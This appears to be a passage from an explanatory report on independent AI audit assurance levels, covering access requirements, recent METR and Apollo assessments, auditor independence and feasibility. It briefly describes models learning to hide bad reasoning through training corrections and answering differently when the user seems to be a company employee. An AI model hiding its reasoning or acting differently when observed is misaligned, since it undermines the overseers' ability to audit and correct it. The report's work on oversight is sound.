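The AAL-2 date depended on companies investing in protecting their secrets and on evaluators standardising their methods. Companies have made progress on protecting secrets, through on-site work and issued laptops, but methods still vary between evaluators. The AAL-3 date also assumed that significant investment would begin soon. AAL-3 calls for monitoring over several years, so even an engagement that started in January 2027 would take years to complete.

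### Placing recent assessments on the scale

Brundage and colleagues placed METR's 2025 sabotage review at AAL-1, but three METR employees are listed as authors on the paper, so the placement is not independent. Nobody awards the levels officially, and the other placements below are interpretations of the published criteria.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* fits AAL-1. METR had better access than most evaluators get, but it assessed four companies in four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and AAL-2 requires months of evidence-gathering.

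METR's study of AI research at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2 in length and evidence. It lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and METR interviewed staff and had data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But its subject was the speed of research and the resulting risks, so it was not an AAL-2 audit of Anthropic's safeguards.

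That study also shows that deep access does not guarantee a precise answer. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but its narrow scope and OpenAI's control over interviews probably keep it below that level.

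### What a developer has to build

The table lists what a developer would need to do for the two lower levels. Brundage and colleagues specify most of the access, but the timing and some practical items follow from the problems described in earlier sections.

| Component | For AAL-1 | For AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled checkpoints, with hashes | Before the audit | Before |
| API with adequate rate limits, reasoning text and token probabilities | Before | Before |
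| Switch for the filters | Before | Before |
| Isolated network and emergency stop for hazardous tests | Before | Before |
| Contract terms on scope, redaction and the auditor's prompts | Before | Before |
| Helpful-only model | During, if the claim requires it | Before |
| Fine-tuning interface | Not needed | Before |
| Full transcripts and a complete list of test runs | Not needed | Before |
| Dated thresholds, approvals and incident records | Before, for the audited system only | Before |
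| Compute records | Not needed | Before |
| Safety case | A summary of safeguards is enough | Before, with supporting documents added during |
| Company laptops or an on-site room | During, if documents are sensitive | Before |
| Protected channel and written rules for staff | Useful, but can wait | Before |
| Interviews | During | During |
| Searches of the training data | Not needed | During |
| Output comparison with the public service | Not needed | During, and again after release |
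| Secure enclave | Optional | During, if either side's material requires it |

Record-keeping has to be in place before the events it covers, which for AAL-2 means before training starts. A developer can open an account or arrange an interview in a day, but it can't recover an overwritten transcript. A developer with little engineering time should therefore begin by keeping every transcript and an automatic list of runs, and can build the fine-tuning interface later.

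MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal by Apollo Research for what training records should contain. The developer would document every point where a training run branched, every dataset it added midway and every training environment it replaced, along with what staff had seen and how they responded. Many small corrections, each of which may be reasonable, could together teach a model to hide bad reasoning. Apollo expects the assessment to run alongside training without delaying the release.

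### Evidence for the levels

No study has shown that an AAL-2 audit is right more often than an AAL-1 audit. The scale is based on experience in other industries and on the plausible idea that auditors make fewer mistakes when they see more. In the auditing games, some forms of deeper access helped the investigators and others misled them. Each higher level also covers more of the company, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a whole system adds sources of variance.

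Working inside a company could slightly distort a test, because an auditor on a company laptop might look like an employee to the model. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee.

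Researchers could test the scale by planting flaws in a mock company's models and records, then having teams with different levels of access look for them. If an AAL-2 team found all 30 independent flaws, the 3/*n* rule would put its miss rate below about 10%. AAL-1 teams would need to look for the same flaws to show whether the extra access made the difference.

Brundage and colleagues call their assurance levels "preliminary sketches" and want an oversight body to specify them more rigorously. They also propose measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would test consistency but not accuracy, since auditors can agree on a wrong conclusion.

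Each level also combines an audit's length, access, scope and independence, which don't always rise together, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. A sensible rule would be to give an audit the level of the weakest of these four and publish its levels for the other three alongside it.

### A level as a badge

A company could advertise an "AAL-2 audit" that covered only one product that performed well, and customers might take it as approval of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to gain an advantage in winning contracts, which would give companies a reason to do this. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the risk to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators already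 say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that companies may work towards the measure instead of safety. They propose that every report state its scope and assurance level, and that an "auditor of auditors" be able to inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed American companies. They concede that financial auditing has still struggled with conflicts of interest and box-ticking since then. As of December 2026, the United States has no national equivalent for AI, so little except reputation stops a weak auditor from claiming to provide a high level of assurance.

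### The supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues say accredited organisations should carry out AAL-2 audits, but the accreditation programme is itself one of their recommendations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says the companies rely on a handful of small groups.

Auditing five leading developers at AAL-2 once a year might take as few as 40 people working full time. This assumes that each audit covers the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues list (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence), and that each kind needs a team like Apollo's, with six people for four months. The total would be 480 person-months a year. The real number is probably higher, since Apollo's six will examine only part of one kind of risk.

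Finding the right 40 people is harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Many such experts work for the developers or own shares in them.

Independence rules shrink the pool further. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with five frontier developers as equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need seven to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could also take other work.

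Their other proposals are to combine specialist groups under one lead auditor, to train academics, and to let recent employees of AI companies fill narrow technical roles but not lead an audit. This could plausibly produce enough people for a few AAL-2 audits a year. AVERI won't fill the gap itself, since Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that plans some pilot audits.

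### Whether AAL-3 and AAL-4 are reachable

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The main difficulty is that an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, even though someone can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

The double-blind test of a Gemini model showed that some of the technology has advanced. But that model fit on a single chip, and MINT Research reports that secure clusters of several machines are the next milestone.

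For AAL-3, permission is at least as big an obstacle as technology. Auditors would need continuous access to internal safety messages, but none of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read its Slack. Someone other than the audited company would also have to pay the auditors, so Anthropic's arrangement of paying Accenture itself would not qualify.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies can start with simpler methods, including permanently embedded auditors, which American regulators already use at large banks and nuclear power plants. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors may come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. AAL-3 requires several auditors and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports, which would reduce that risk. With those in place, a determined company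 could probably begin an AAL-3 pilot within a year or two. AAL-4 also needs tamper-evident hardware and software throughout the company. Cooperation can't replace these, because AAL-4 assurance is meant to hold even if the company is lying.
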